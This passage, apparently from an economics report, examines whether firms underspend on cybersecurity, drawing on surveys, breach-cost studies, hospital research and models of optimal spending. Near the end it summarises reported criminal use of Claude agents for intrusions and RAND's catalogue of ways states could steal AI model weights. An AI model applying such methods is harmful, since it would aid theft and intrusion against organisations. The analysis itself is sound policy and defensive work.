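Customers may not punish a firm for a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) looked for lost sales at 302 Home Depot stores in the 11 weeks after the company's 2014 breach became public. It compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, within three miles with 114 that did not, because angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. It found no difference in sales. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16%, but the figures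 for customer visits rule out a fall of more than about 5%. The method would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally. Even so, if a breach of 56 million card numbers did not send shoppers to a rival within three miles, most firms have little reason to fear losing customers when they disclose a breach.

California's law applied to personal data, such as a name combined with an account number. It would not have required a company to disclose a theft of only trade secrets or a model's weights, and companies rarely disclose such thefts voluntarily. Moore proposed collecting companies' reports of espionage and passing the combined figures to the World Trade Organization. The figures would give managers some idea of a risk they can seldom see in their own records.

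## What studies across sectors find

Most evidence that firms spend too little on security comes from government assessments, surveys and checks on what firms do. Very little of it compares a firm's spending with an estimate of the optimal amount. Studies more often show that breaches hurt people outside the firm, that firms lack some recommended protection, or that attackers got in.

### Official findings of market failure

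In 2018 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, concluded that there was "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity because part of the cost of a breach falls on people outside the firm. The Council did not measure what firms spend. Its evidence was a set of cases in which a breach did great harm to a firm's customers and partners.

One was the 2014 breach at Home Depot, which cost the retailer about $300 million, a third of which insurance covered. The banks and credit unions that had issued the 56 million stolen card numbers also had to refund fraud and replace cards. A credit union association estimated this cost at $8 a card, or about $440 million. If all of that were external, k would be about 1.5, and under the square-root rule the social optimum would be about 1.6 times the private one. The true ratio could be lower, because the association represented lenders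 who wanted compensation, and Home Depot later settled with them and so bore some of the cost. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out the cardholders' time and trouble.

Share prices reflect only the losses investors expect the victim itself to bear. Across the 290 attacks the Council studied, the victim's market value fell by an average of 0.8% in the week after news of the attack.

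The Council also estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, or roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP. A large total does not prove that firms underinvest, because some losses remain even when security spending is at the level best for society, as they did for the pharmacy.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made a similar argument about banks in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024. It put financial firms' direct losses from cyber incidents over two decades at about $12 billion, but it worried more that the harm from an attack on one bank could spread through frightened depositors or a shared supplier. The IMF found modest but fairly persistent withdrawals from smaller American banks after attacks. The risk of losing deposits gives a bank a reason to protect itself, but it has much less reason to consider the damage that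 a wider panic would do to other banks. The IMF concluded that private incentives may fall short of what society needs.

The British government also pointed to harm beyond the company attacked when it introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. One example was the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and cost an estimated £32.7 million. The bill would extend security duties to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, because a failure at one can affect many clients.

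These assessments give good reasons to expect an externality shortfall. None of them estimates how much more firms should spend.

### What firms report about themselves

Surveys come closer to measuring what firms do. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. In 72% of them, senior managers considered cybersecurity a high priority. Yet only 30% of the businesses had assessed their cyber risks in the past year, and only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days.

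The national averages mostly describe very small firms, because most British businesses have fewer than ten employees. Larger firms do much more.

| Share of British businesses | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal policy on cyber risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Have a board member responsible for cybersecurity | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
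| Review the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

A small firm usually has less to lose, so it has reason to spend less on security, and a missing policy document does not show mismanagement. The case for mismanagement is stronger when a firm lacks protection that costs very little. Only 43% of the smallest firms require two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, compared with 90% of large ones. If it cost a small firm £100 a year in staff time and lowered the chance of a hijacked account from 5% to 1%, it would be worth having as long as a hijacked account cost the firm more than £2,500.

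More than half of large firms do not review the risks from their immediate suppliers, and only 6% of all businesses review risks further along the supply chain. Firms that skip these reviews may be misjudging their own risk. They may also have concluded, as in the two-firm game, that they can do little about another company's security.

A European survey covers organisations whose failure would probably do more damage. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) reports a survey of 1,080 organisations for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. All were in sectors that the EU's network security law, NIS2, treats as highly critical, such as energy, banking and health, and 83% were large. The median organisation spent €1.5 million on security in 2024. Security took up about 9% of IT budgets, nearly the same share as the year before.

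When asked what had driven this spending, 70% named regulation. Some organisations may spend more than their private optimum because the law requires it, which would reduce any underspending caused by externalities. But security managers may also cite the law because that argument gets them funding, in which case they might have spent about as much without it. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

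Researchers claim to have found underinvestment directly in other surveys. Abrardi and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Gordon and others in which senior executives at private American firms reported widespread underinvestment. Gordon and colleagues attributed it to the difficulty of measuring returns and to a "wait-and-see" attitude. Waiting can be sensible, as in Böhme and Moore's model, even though it sounds like mismanagement.

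Abrardi and colleagues also cite Bank of Italy research in which the median Italian firm spent €4,530 on security, roughly 15% of a typical worker's annual gross wage. They consider firms' spending inadequate given that nearly 90% of firms know they could be attacked. But knowing about a risk doesn't determine how much a firm should spend on it. About one in four Italian firms reported an attack over five years, and if most attacks did little damage, €4,530 a year could be enough for many of them.

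### Slow repairs and untested defences

Delays in fixing known flaws are more informative than budgets because they show what the money achieved. In the ENISA survey, 28% of organisations took more than three months on average to fix critical flaws in their most important systems, including 23% of large organisations and 51% of small and medium-sized ones. Philippou and colleagues cite data from the security company VulnCheck suggesting that a fix is already available for about two-thirds of the flaws attackers exploit. Organisations that are slow to fix flaws are therefore vulnerable even to attackers with no secret methods.

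The delay may still be in the organisation's own interest. Old systems and industrial equipment were the most common main obstacle to meeting the EU's requirements, named by 27%. Suppose a factory must stop production to install an update, which would cost it €200,000, and waiting three months for planned maintenance adds a 1% chance of an outage that would cost it €10 million. The expected loss from waiting is €100,000, so the factory should wait. If the outage would also cost its customers €30 million, the expected loss to everyone is €400,000, and the factory should install the update at once. Without figures like these, we can't tell whether a slow repair reflects mismanagement, an externality shortfall, or neither.

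Failing to check security is harder to justify. About 30% of the organisations had not tested or assessed their security in the past year, and among small and medium-sized ones the figure was 63%. Yet 83% of all organisations felt relatively well prepared for ransomware, so at least 13% must have felt prepared without having checked in that time.

Companies that manage other organisations' IT or security did worse than average. Of these companies, 43% had not tested their own security in the past year, and 45% took more than three months to fix critical flaws. Their clients share the consequences, so this is some of the survey's best evidence that externalities lead firms to underspend. It also supports the British government's decision to include such companies in its bill.

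At least half of these companies also took no part in sharing information about threats, and the same was true in public administration, space and waste water. Across all sectors, 81% of organisations shared at least some information. The low participation in these four sectors fits Bono's argument that firms contribute too little to shared detection, but the sectors had only recently come under the EU's rules, so their organisations may not yet have had anywhere to share.

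### Defence contractors' own scores

The ENISA survey relies on organisations' descriptions of themselves. In defence contracting, outsiders sometimes examine the same systems that firms have described, which provides a check on the firms' claims. American contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements, and many have had to report their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110.

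In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the official record until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena. According to the US Department of Justice, the company admitted these facts and agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million.

A company in a fraud case is probably not typical, but the Pentagon's inspector general audited a group of contractors in 2019 and also found that they did not consistently apply required protections, such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. The Pentagon has since begun to require outside assessments for many contractors.

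In these cases, contractors' security fell short of the standard in their contracts. That is closest to a protection gap, although meeting the standard would not necessarily keep out a determined state. The incentives also suggest an externality shortfall, because a contractor that admits to a low score may lose work, while the armed forces bear most of the harm if someone steals a weapon design. Respondents to an anonymous survey have less reason to exaggerate their security, so the British and European figures are probably less inflated than contractors' scores.

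### Finance, health care and infrastructure

ENISA's *NIS360* (2026) rates sectors on how well developed their security is, which it calls maturity, and on how much society depends on them. Paganini's *ENISA NIS360 2026* (2026) reports that banking, electricity and telecommunications were the most mature. Health, water, rail and space were still in the "risk zone", where maturity lags behind a sector's importance. ComplexDiscovery's *Europe's critical sectors are maturing* notes that the scores rely heavily on what organisations and their supervisors report, so they do not measure how well defences would hold up in an attack.

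The table shows these ratings alongside British figures on boards and an older count of breaches, which the telecommunications company Verizon made and the Council of Economic Advisers reproduced.

| Sector | ENISA's rating, 2026 | British firms with a board member responsible for cybersecurity | Share of the 1,935 breaches Verizon recorded for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Banking among the most mature | 54% | 24% |
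| Health care | In the risk zone | 38% | 15% |
| Utilities | Electricity among the most mature, water in the risk zone | 33% (includes manufacturing) | 1% |
| Transport | Rail in the risk zone | 17% | 1% |

Each British sector figure comes from about 100 firms, except for utilities and manufacturing, where the sample was 205. The margins of error are roughly seven to ten percentage points either way, so the difference between health care and utilities may be due to chance, but the difference between finance and transport is too large for that.

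Finance appears to be both the best prepared of these sectors and the most often breached. Banks attract more attackers because they hold money and valuable data, and they have long been regulated. In the ENISA survey, 81% of banks felt prepared for an attack that came through a supplier, while no other sector exceeded 62%. Philippou and colleagues attribute this to stricter European rules on banks' suppliers. But banks also have a strong reason to invest in security without regulation, because thieves may take the bank's own money. We therefore can't infer from banks how much regulation would achieve in a sector where the losses fall mainly on others.

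Health care is one of the more convincing cases of underspending caused by externalities, because its security is immature and patients bear much of the harm from attacks. Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. But a hospital that pays for security by hiring fewer nurses may also endanger patients, so the best level of security spending for society depends on what the hospital would give up.

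The gap in cybersecurity between electricity and water is harder to explain by external costs alone. A long failure of either would harm far more people than the company's owners, yet ENISA rates electricity as mature and water as lagging. Differences in size, money and regulation probably matter too. Many water suppliers are small local bodies, and the ENISA survey found that smaller organisations struggle more with budgets and hiring.

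### Whether spending and rules prevent breaches

Even a sector that clearly underspends on security would gain little from spending more unless doing so reduced breaches. Much of the evidence on whether it does comes from American hospitals, because federal law requires them to report large breaches of patient data.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) combined records on more than 5,000 American hospitals with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. The researchers expected hospitals with more security technology to suffer fewer breaches, but found no direct effect. Security investments did more to prevent breaches at hospitals that had built the technology into their daily work than at those that had adopted it mainly for show. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to have adopted it for show.

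Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson reached a compatible result in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014). Health care organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures and got more for their money than those that invested in response to a breach. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. This may be because managers choose better when they act voluntarily, or because the organisations that needed outside pressure were already worse at security.

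Kwon and Johnson later tested the effect of a federal programme more directly in *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018). The programme paid hospitals to use electronic health records if they attested that they met certain standards, including on data protection. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how breaches changed in each group.

| Type of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
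|---|---|---|
| Attacks from outside | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidents by staff | More | Fewer |
| Deliberate misuse by staff | No link | No link |

The early rise in accidents is plausible, because staff were learning new systems. It also shows that a study's conclusion can depend heavily on the period covered, since a researcher who looked only at the first year would have concluded that the programme made hospitals less safe.

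These studies suggest that the breach function in the Gordon-Loeb model differs a great deal between hospitals. A rule that forces every hospital to buy the same equipment would help some much more than others. However, none of these studies shows that hospitals spend enough. Kwon and Johnson compared the value of early and late spending, but they did not weigh the value of spending more against its cost.

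Breach figures can also improve for unclear reasons. In DSIT's survey, the share of information and communication firms that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in a year, although the share that experienced any breach or attack did not change significantly. DSIT suggests the sector's defences against serious attacks may be getting stronger. The fall may also be due to chance, because the latest figure comes from only 81 firms and a comparison of a dozen sectors is more likely to include a large random change in one of them.

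### Why security is hard to measure

The British survey counts only the breaches that firms noticed and were willing to mention. Only 40% of the businesses that had identified a breach had reported their most disruptive one outside the organisation. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, argue that nobody knows how many breaches occur in a year, because organisations define breaches differently and many go undetected. Researchers have not agreed whether to count the people, devices, accounts or organisations at risk.

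Missing reports can make one group look worse than another. Verizon's data for 2016 include 606 security incidents at small organisations, of which 433 (71%) were confirmed breaches. Large organisations had 22,273 incidents and 278 breaches, about 1%. The Council of Economic Advisers took this as a sign that small companies are less able to stop an intrusion. However, 20,751 of the incidents at large organisations were in the public sector. Excluding public bodies, 14% of incidents at large organisations were breaches, compared with 72% at small ones. Some of the remaining difference may arise because small firms often have nobody to record failed attacks, and notice an attack only after data have been taken.

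Comparing breaches with budgets also misleads when well-defended firms attract more attacks. Suppose a bank faces 20 serious attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, while a small clinic faces one attack with a 10% chance. The bank's yearly chance of a breach is 18%, compared with the clinic's 10%, even though the bank is better defended. Abrardi and colleagues report that large American companies with a chief information officer were more likely to suffer attacks. Those companies may have been more attractive targets, or better at noticing attacks and more willing to disclose them.

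Spending figures are only a rough measure of security, and changes in them can mislead. Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025) warn in *NIS Investments 2025 Survey data companion document* that a change from one year to the next may come from a different mix of respondents. Security's share of the IT budget can also fall while security spending rises. If a firm's IT budget grows from €10 million to €15 million and its security budget grows from €900,000 to €1.2 million, security spending rises by a third but its share falls from 9% to 8%.

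Companies that sell security services paid for many of the best-known estimates of loss. The Council cites a 2014 PwC survey, which put the average cost of cyber incidents at $2.7 million, and a 2017 Ponemon Institute survey, which put it at $21 million per event. PwC sells security advice, as does Accenture, which sponsored the Ponemon study. Ponemon surveyed relatively large companies, which may explain the difference without any commercial motive. But a firm that used the wrong estimate could make a serious mistake, because under the fraction formula with β = 1, an eightfold difference in potential loss changes optimal spending by a factor of almost three.

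Official surveys avoid that conflict of interest. The Office for Statistics Regulation examined the British survey for the first time in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026). DSIT reports that the review found the statistics clear and insightful, and says it will consider most of the recommendations for next year's edition.

Experiments could avoid some of these difficulties. Dykstra and Yurcik point out that a compromised computer, unlike a patient, can be wiped and restarted, which makes it easier to test defences under controlled conditions. A government could, for example, offer free security monitoring to a randomly chosen half of a large group of small firms, and have the same investigators look for breaches in both halves. Random selection should mean that the two halves attract similar numbers of attackers, so the difference in breaches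 would show how much risk the monitoring removed, which is the part of the breach function that firms find hardest to estimate.

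## The case that firms limit security spending rationally

Much of what looks like neglect in the surveys, such as repairing flaws slowly or skipping security tests, may be sensible management. Several researchers, including some who work on security, argue that breaches usually cost firms little and that preventing them often costs more.

### What a typical breach costs

According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical data breach cost the firm about $200,000, and most cyber incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. These figures cover expenses such as investigating the breach, notifying customers and dealing with lawsuits. Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, based them on about 12,000 incidents recorded by Advisen, a company that supplies insurers with data on corporate losses. The incidents included data breaches,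 thefts of intellectual property, phishing, and companies' own misuse of personal information.

Romanosky compared this with an estimate that businesses lose 5% of their revenue to fraud, and concluded that firms have no strong incentive to invest more in security. He suggested that they may already be "doing the right thing", in which case government policies to make them more careful would be unnecessary.

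The comparison with fraud may explain why a chief executive gives security little attention, but it doesn't show that the budget is right. A firm that loses millions to fraud should still pay $1,000 for a measure that prevents $5,000 of breach losses. The typical company's annual security spending, which was also roughly $200,000, is more revealing. If no breach could cost more than that, the spending would pay for itself only by preventing at least one breach every year. Most firms probably wouldn't suffer that many even without the spending, so they were either overspending or guarding against something much worse than the typical breach.

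Estimates that include lost customers and brand damage are far higher. eWeek's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches* cites a $150 million estimate from Deloitte, which sells security advice. Nobody has a reliable way to measure such costs.

### Advice that costs more than it saves

The burden of preventing an attack is easiest to see for individuals. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that computer users who ignore security advice are usually right to do so. He gives the example of an attack that affects 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. The average user loses six minutes a year to it, so even advice that prevented the attack completely would waste time overall if following it took more than about one second a day.

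Much real advice takes longer than that to follow. Experts told users to avoid phishing sites by inspecting web addresses for misspellings and other signs of forgery. If 180 million Americans spent a minute a day on this, their time, valued at twice the minimum wage, would be worth about $16 billion a year. Herley estimates that this is roughly a hundred times all losses from phishing. Users also had little of their own money at risk, since American banks refunded most online fraud.

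Passwords are a similar case. The average user had 25 accounts but only six or seven passwords, so a user who followed the rule against reusing them would have had to remember nearly four times as many. Longer or more complex passwords would not have helped against a thief who recorded the user's keystrokes.

One of Herley's calculations looks doubtful. He treats PayPal's fraud rate as a share of its revenue, and concludes that its 70 million users should each spend no more than about a minute a year on all its security advice. Payment companies normally express fraud as a share of the money they handle, which is many times their revenue, so the limit may be closer to half an hour. Herley also assumes that advice could save no more than current losses. That is reasonable for new advice, but losses might rise if people abandoned the precautions they already take.

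### Costs outside the security budget

A firm pays for its employees' time, so it bears the costs Herley describes. If a company with 1,000 employees adds a login check that takes each of them one minute a day, it loses about 3,800 hours of work over 230 working days, or about $190,000 at $50 an hour. This cost does not appear in the security budget.

Delays and compliance work add to the cost of security. A sales team that waits two weeks for approval to use new software may lose a customer, and delays are especially costly for firms that compete on speed, as AI developers do. If a supplier has 200 business customers and each sends it a security questionnaire that takes six hours to answer, it spends 1,200 hours on paperwork that does not in itself keep attackers out.

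The Gordon-Loeb model can include these costs. Suppose every dollar that the firm in the worked example spends on security also costs it a dollar in lost staff time. It should then stop when the last dollar in the budget saves two dollars of expected loss:

−S′(z,v) × L = 2

The firm's optimal budget falls from $675,000 to about $448,000, and its breach probability rises from just under 8% to 11%. An outsider who looked only at the budget would conclude that the firm was underspending by $227,000, even though the lower budget is optimal for the firm itself.

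Security rules can also fail because they are a burden. Herley cites Adams and Sasse's finding that users with little motivation and a poor understanding of the threats got around password policies. The rules then burden the firm without protecting it. But because such burdens are hard to measure, managers can also use them to excuse neglect. The burden of a second login check would not have justified Change Healthcare's decision to leave it off a remote-access portal.

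### Why most weak targets escape attack

Many people and firms have weak defences, yet far fewer of them suffer than one would expect. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley argue that this is because a criminal who attacks large numbers of people has to make a profit on average, and most weaknesses can't be exploited profitably at that scale. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a criminal into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

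Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* develops this argument. Some attacks, such as spam, cost little more to aim at a million people than at a thousand, so everyone needs protection from them. Most kinds of attack require work on each victim, so the attacker must first find victims profitable enough to justify that work.

Let d be the proportion of potential targets that would be profitable to attack, and T the proportion of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When d is small, the attacker needs a visible sign that is at least T/d times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be 500 times as common. Signs that good are rare, and even after decades of medical research, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer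 as among women without it. An attacker can be stricter about whom to attack, but will then miss most of the profitable targets.

Breaking in also doesn't guarantee that a thief gets paid. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with thousands of stolen passwords still needs accomplices to send the money on by an irreversible method. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

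In the Gordon-Loeb model, all this lowers t, the probability of an attack. A small firm with poor defences may be right to leave them that way, and if visible defences mainly divert attackers to other firms, some firms may spend too much. The argument is weaker for a company with something obviously valuable. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that an attacker who works on victims one at a time needs their value to be visible and concentrated in a few of them. He also limits the reasoning in the later article to attackers who want money.

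### A society that copes with insecure systems

The mathematician and cryptographer Andrew Odlyzko makes the same kind of argument about society as a whole. In his essay "Cybersecurity is not very important", he points out that the world has prospered with insecure computers, without the giant digital catastrophes that people have long predicted. He told Communications of the ACM that familiar measures would have prevented most of the damaging attacks, and that organisations did not adopt these measures because security was not very important to them. Companies and the police have limited online crime by adapting methods from the physical world. Odlyzko would put more effort into recovery, especially backups that are hard to corrupt, because these also help after a storm or a programming error.

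He expects a devastating attack at some point, and thinks governments rather than businesses should deal with attackers who have a state's resources. He also says that the companies that lost large databases of personal information now see that they misjudged the risk, so he in effect concedes some mismanagement.

Odlyzko's evidence shows that total harm has been bearable, but it doesn't show that more prevention would have been wasteful. An economy can grow for decades while its firms pass up thousands of security fixes that would have paid for themselves. Past harm may also be a poor guide to future harm. Bruce Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepts that the record so far is good but worries that this will change as computers gain the ability to act in the physical world, where a security failure can kill people.

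### The few breaches that cause most of the loss

Romanosky's figure for a typical breach is the median, so half of all breaches cost less. A firm setting its budget needs the average, because its expected loss includes rare disasters. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives both figures for the 921 incidents in Romanosky's data that had a known cost. The median was $250,000 and the average was $7.84 million, about 31 times as much. The most expensive incident cost $750 million.

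CISA considers the average a poor measure because a few extreme cases distort it. In another dataset, removing the largest of 62 public-sector incidents cut the average from $2.6 million to $1.2 million. Extreme cases make the average hard to estimate, but a firm that ignored them would leave out most of its risk.

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a later version of the Advisen data. For incidents from 2015 to 2024, it reports a median loss of $603,000 and an average of $14 million, with one incident in 20 costing more than $32 million. If losses follow a lognormal distribution, a common model in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve, the median and the $32 million figure imply that the costliest 5% of incidents account for nearly 80% of all losses, and the least costly half for less than 1%. They also imply an average of $11 million, below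 the reported $14 million, so actual losses may be even more concentrated.

The last column of the table gives the average loss for firms of different sizes, estimated with the same method. These estimates are rough, especially for the largest firms.

| Firm's annual revenue | Median loss | Loss exceeded by one incident in 20 | Estimated average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | $2.5 million |
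| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million | $3.4 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | $18 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million | $154 million |

Even for the smallest firms, the average loss is about seven times the typical (median) loss. If the firm in the worked example mistook the typical loss for the average, it would underestimate its potential loss by a factor of seven and spend about $193,000 instead of $675,000. Nobody has shown that managers make this mistake, but Romanosky's conclusion about incentives relies on the typical loss, which is the wrong figure for setting a budget.

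Losses have also grown. After adjusting for inflation, Cyentia Institute finds that the median loss per incident rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, and that the loss exceeded in one incident in ten rose from $6.0 million to $28.5 million. As a share of the victim's annual revenue, the median loss rose from 0.08% to 0.65%, above the 0.4% that Romanosky reported for most incidents. A typical firm's annual chance of a significant incident rose from 2.5% to 9.3%.

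However, the worst losses grew more slowly than typical ones, and they did not grow in every category. For ransomware, the loss that one in ten incidents exceeded rose from $5.0 million to $27.6 million, but for other intrusions it fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. The study covers only losses that became public, so changes in what firms must disclose could account for part of the trend. It also covers mostly direct losses and ends before the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

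For a small firm, the worst losses may exceed what the firm is worth. Cyentia Institute finds that the top 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue. If a company worth $3 million causes $9 million of damage, its owners can lose only the $3 million, and its creditors and customers bear the rest. Losses above the company's value give the owners no further reason to spend on security, but they increase the cost to others.

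### Attacks that AI carries out

Florêncio and Herley's explanation depends heavily on the cost of working on each victim, which AI can reduce. Suppose an attack takes $100 of skilled labour per target and a success brings in $5,000. The attacker breaks even if one attack in 50 succeeds. If only one target in 10,000 is profitable, the attacker has to pick targets using a sign that is about 200 times as common among profitable targets as among others. If AI lowers the cost to $1, the attacker breaks even with one success in 5,000, and the sign needs to be only about twice as common. Below 50 cents, the attacker can profit by attacking everyone.

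Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used its Claude models in this way between December 2025 and August 2026. One used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Such a search doesn't need AI, but exploiting the results used to require someone who understood each victim's systems, and Anthropic reports that AI now makes this trivial. Another, whose AI agents did nearly all the work, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers also stole victims' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so they did not always pay for the AI.

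Anthropic concludes that obscurity no longer protects anyone, and that everything connected to the internet is a potential target. But it chose these cases because they were notable, and they don't show how often attackers now reach the small, unremarkable firms that Florêncio and Herley had in mind, or whether attacking such firms is profitable.

Getting paid had already become easier before these attacks. An extortionist doesn't need to find a buyer for stolen data, because the victim pays to get it back or keep it private. In Cyentia Institute's data, the median loss from a ransomware incident rose twentyfold between 2008 and 2024, to $3.2 million.

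Murphy and Stone argue that there are few attacks on weak firms because skilled attackers are scarce, and they expect AI to end that scarcity. The cases from 2026 support the direction of change they predict, but not yet its size. If the chance of an attack on the firm in the worked example doubled, its private optimum would rise from $675,000 to $995,000. A budget that was rational in 2011 could therefore be a mismanagement shortfall now, even if nothing inside the firm has changed.

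### Whose losses the argument counts

If the sceptics are right and every firm spends exactly its private optimum, there is no mismanagement shortfall, but the whole externality shortfall remains, as it did for the pharmacy. Romanosky's evidence about firms' own losses therefore cannot show that government policy is unnecessary. Bruce Schneier (2016) raised this objection when the study appeared, arguing in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that the low cost to companies leaves out the losses other people bear and is a sign of market failure.

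The externality shortfall grows as a firm bears less of a given total harm. Suppose a breach of the firm in the worked example does $20 million of total damage, so that the social optimum is $995,000. If the firm bears half the damage, its private optimum is $675,000 and the shortfall is $320,000. If it bears a tenth, its private optimum is about $246,000 and the shortfall is about $749,000.

Some of the sceptics' other arguments do bear on the social optimum. Herley, for example, compares the time that all users would spend on a precaution with the combined losses of users and banks. If the time is worth more than the losses, the precaution isn't worthwhile for society either. But that has to be shown for each measure, and his examples concern advice to individuals, not the protection of servers that hold other people's data.

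Romanosky proposed that insurers could charge lower premiums to firms that improve their security. An insurer gains from a client's precautions only through the claims it avoids paying, so the discount would reflect the losses the policy covers. The discount would give the pharmacy no reason to prevent the harm to its customers.

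## What changes when the attacker is a state

The sceptics' arguments mostly concern attackers who want money. The Gordon-Loeb model doesn't exclude states, but it holds the chance of an attack fixed and assumes that each dollar spent on security helps, though less than the one before. Both assumptions may fail when an intelligence service wants the weights of a frontier AI model.

### An attacker that does not need a profit

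Raising the cost of a break-in deters a state less than it deters a criminal. Security specialists sometimes estimate that cost from the price of the tools, such as $500,000 for an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code. RAND warns that this overstates what an attack costs a state, which has already paid for its tools and uses them many times. If a state uses a $500,000 flaw in ten operations, the flaw costs it $50,000 per operation.

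A stolen model can also be worth more to a state than any price it could sell for. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that can automate AI research, because whoever has them could use them to build better models quickly. A state might want such a model for itself. It might also want to stop a rival from having one, and sabotage would serve that purpose as well as theft.

The resources an attack requires still deter states to some extent. SL5-class operations are rare even for the top cyber powers, so if stealing a developer's model requires one, a state has to want that model more than almost any other target. A state that exploits an unknown software flaw also risks losing the use of it, because a victim who notices the attack can report the flaw to the software's maker. Good monitoring may therefore deter a state more than another preventive measure of the same price.

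### Persistence against one target

Better defences may send a burglar to another house, but a state that wants one particular model can keep attacking the same developer for years, which changes the value of a given improvement in security. RAND's experts rated each method of attack by its chance of success in a single operation, and RAND notes that a state that makes many attempts is more likely to succeed at least once.

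Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a state makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If the developer halves the success rate of each attempt to 5%, the overall chance falls only to 64%. To bring the overall chance down to 10%, the developer would have to cut the success rate of each attempt about twentyfold, to 0.5%. Real attempts are not fully independent. A developer that catches one may block others like it, so the overall chance is probably lower than these figures.

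State attackers are difficult to detect. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based on input from 21 experts, notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years before anyone noticed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer's own record of past attacks is therefore an even worse guide to its risk from states than to its risk from criminals.

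This also weakens Böhme and Moore's case for waiting to fix weak points until attackers reveal them. Waiting works only if the firm notices the first breach and can absorb the loss. A developer cannot take back stolen weights, so fixing the weakness after a theft protects only its later models.

### Many ways in

RAND lists 38 methods of stealing model weights, in nine groups. Eight of the methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. The full list includes using software flaws that nobody else knows about, bribing or blackmailing staff, getting an agent hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, and reading a computer's secrets from its electromagnetic emissions. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Even a security company can be vulnerable, as Kaspersky was when attackers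 put spyware on its employees' iPhones.

RAND concludes that extra spending against one group of attack methods does not make up for a gap in the defenses against another. To see how this affects the value of partial protection, suppose an attacker can reach a model's weights through a software flaw, an insider or a supplier. Each route works 80% of the time unless the developer closes it completely. A less determined attacker picks one route at random and gives up if it fails, while a state tries all three.

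| Ways in that the developer has closed | Breach probability, attacker who tries one way | Breach probability, attacker who tries all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99.2% |
| One | 53% | 96% |
| Two | 27% | 80% |
| All three | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a breach would cost the developer $10 million and closing each way in costs $2 million. Against the first attacker, each closure saves about $2.7 million, so all three are worth buying. Against the state, the first closure saves $320,000, the second $1.6 million and the third $8 million, so the developer should buy all three, for $6 million, or none.

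A manager who followed Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's block-by-block procedure would stop before the first closure and never learn that the full set was worth having. The full set costs 60% of the expected loss, so the 37% ceiling fails here too.

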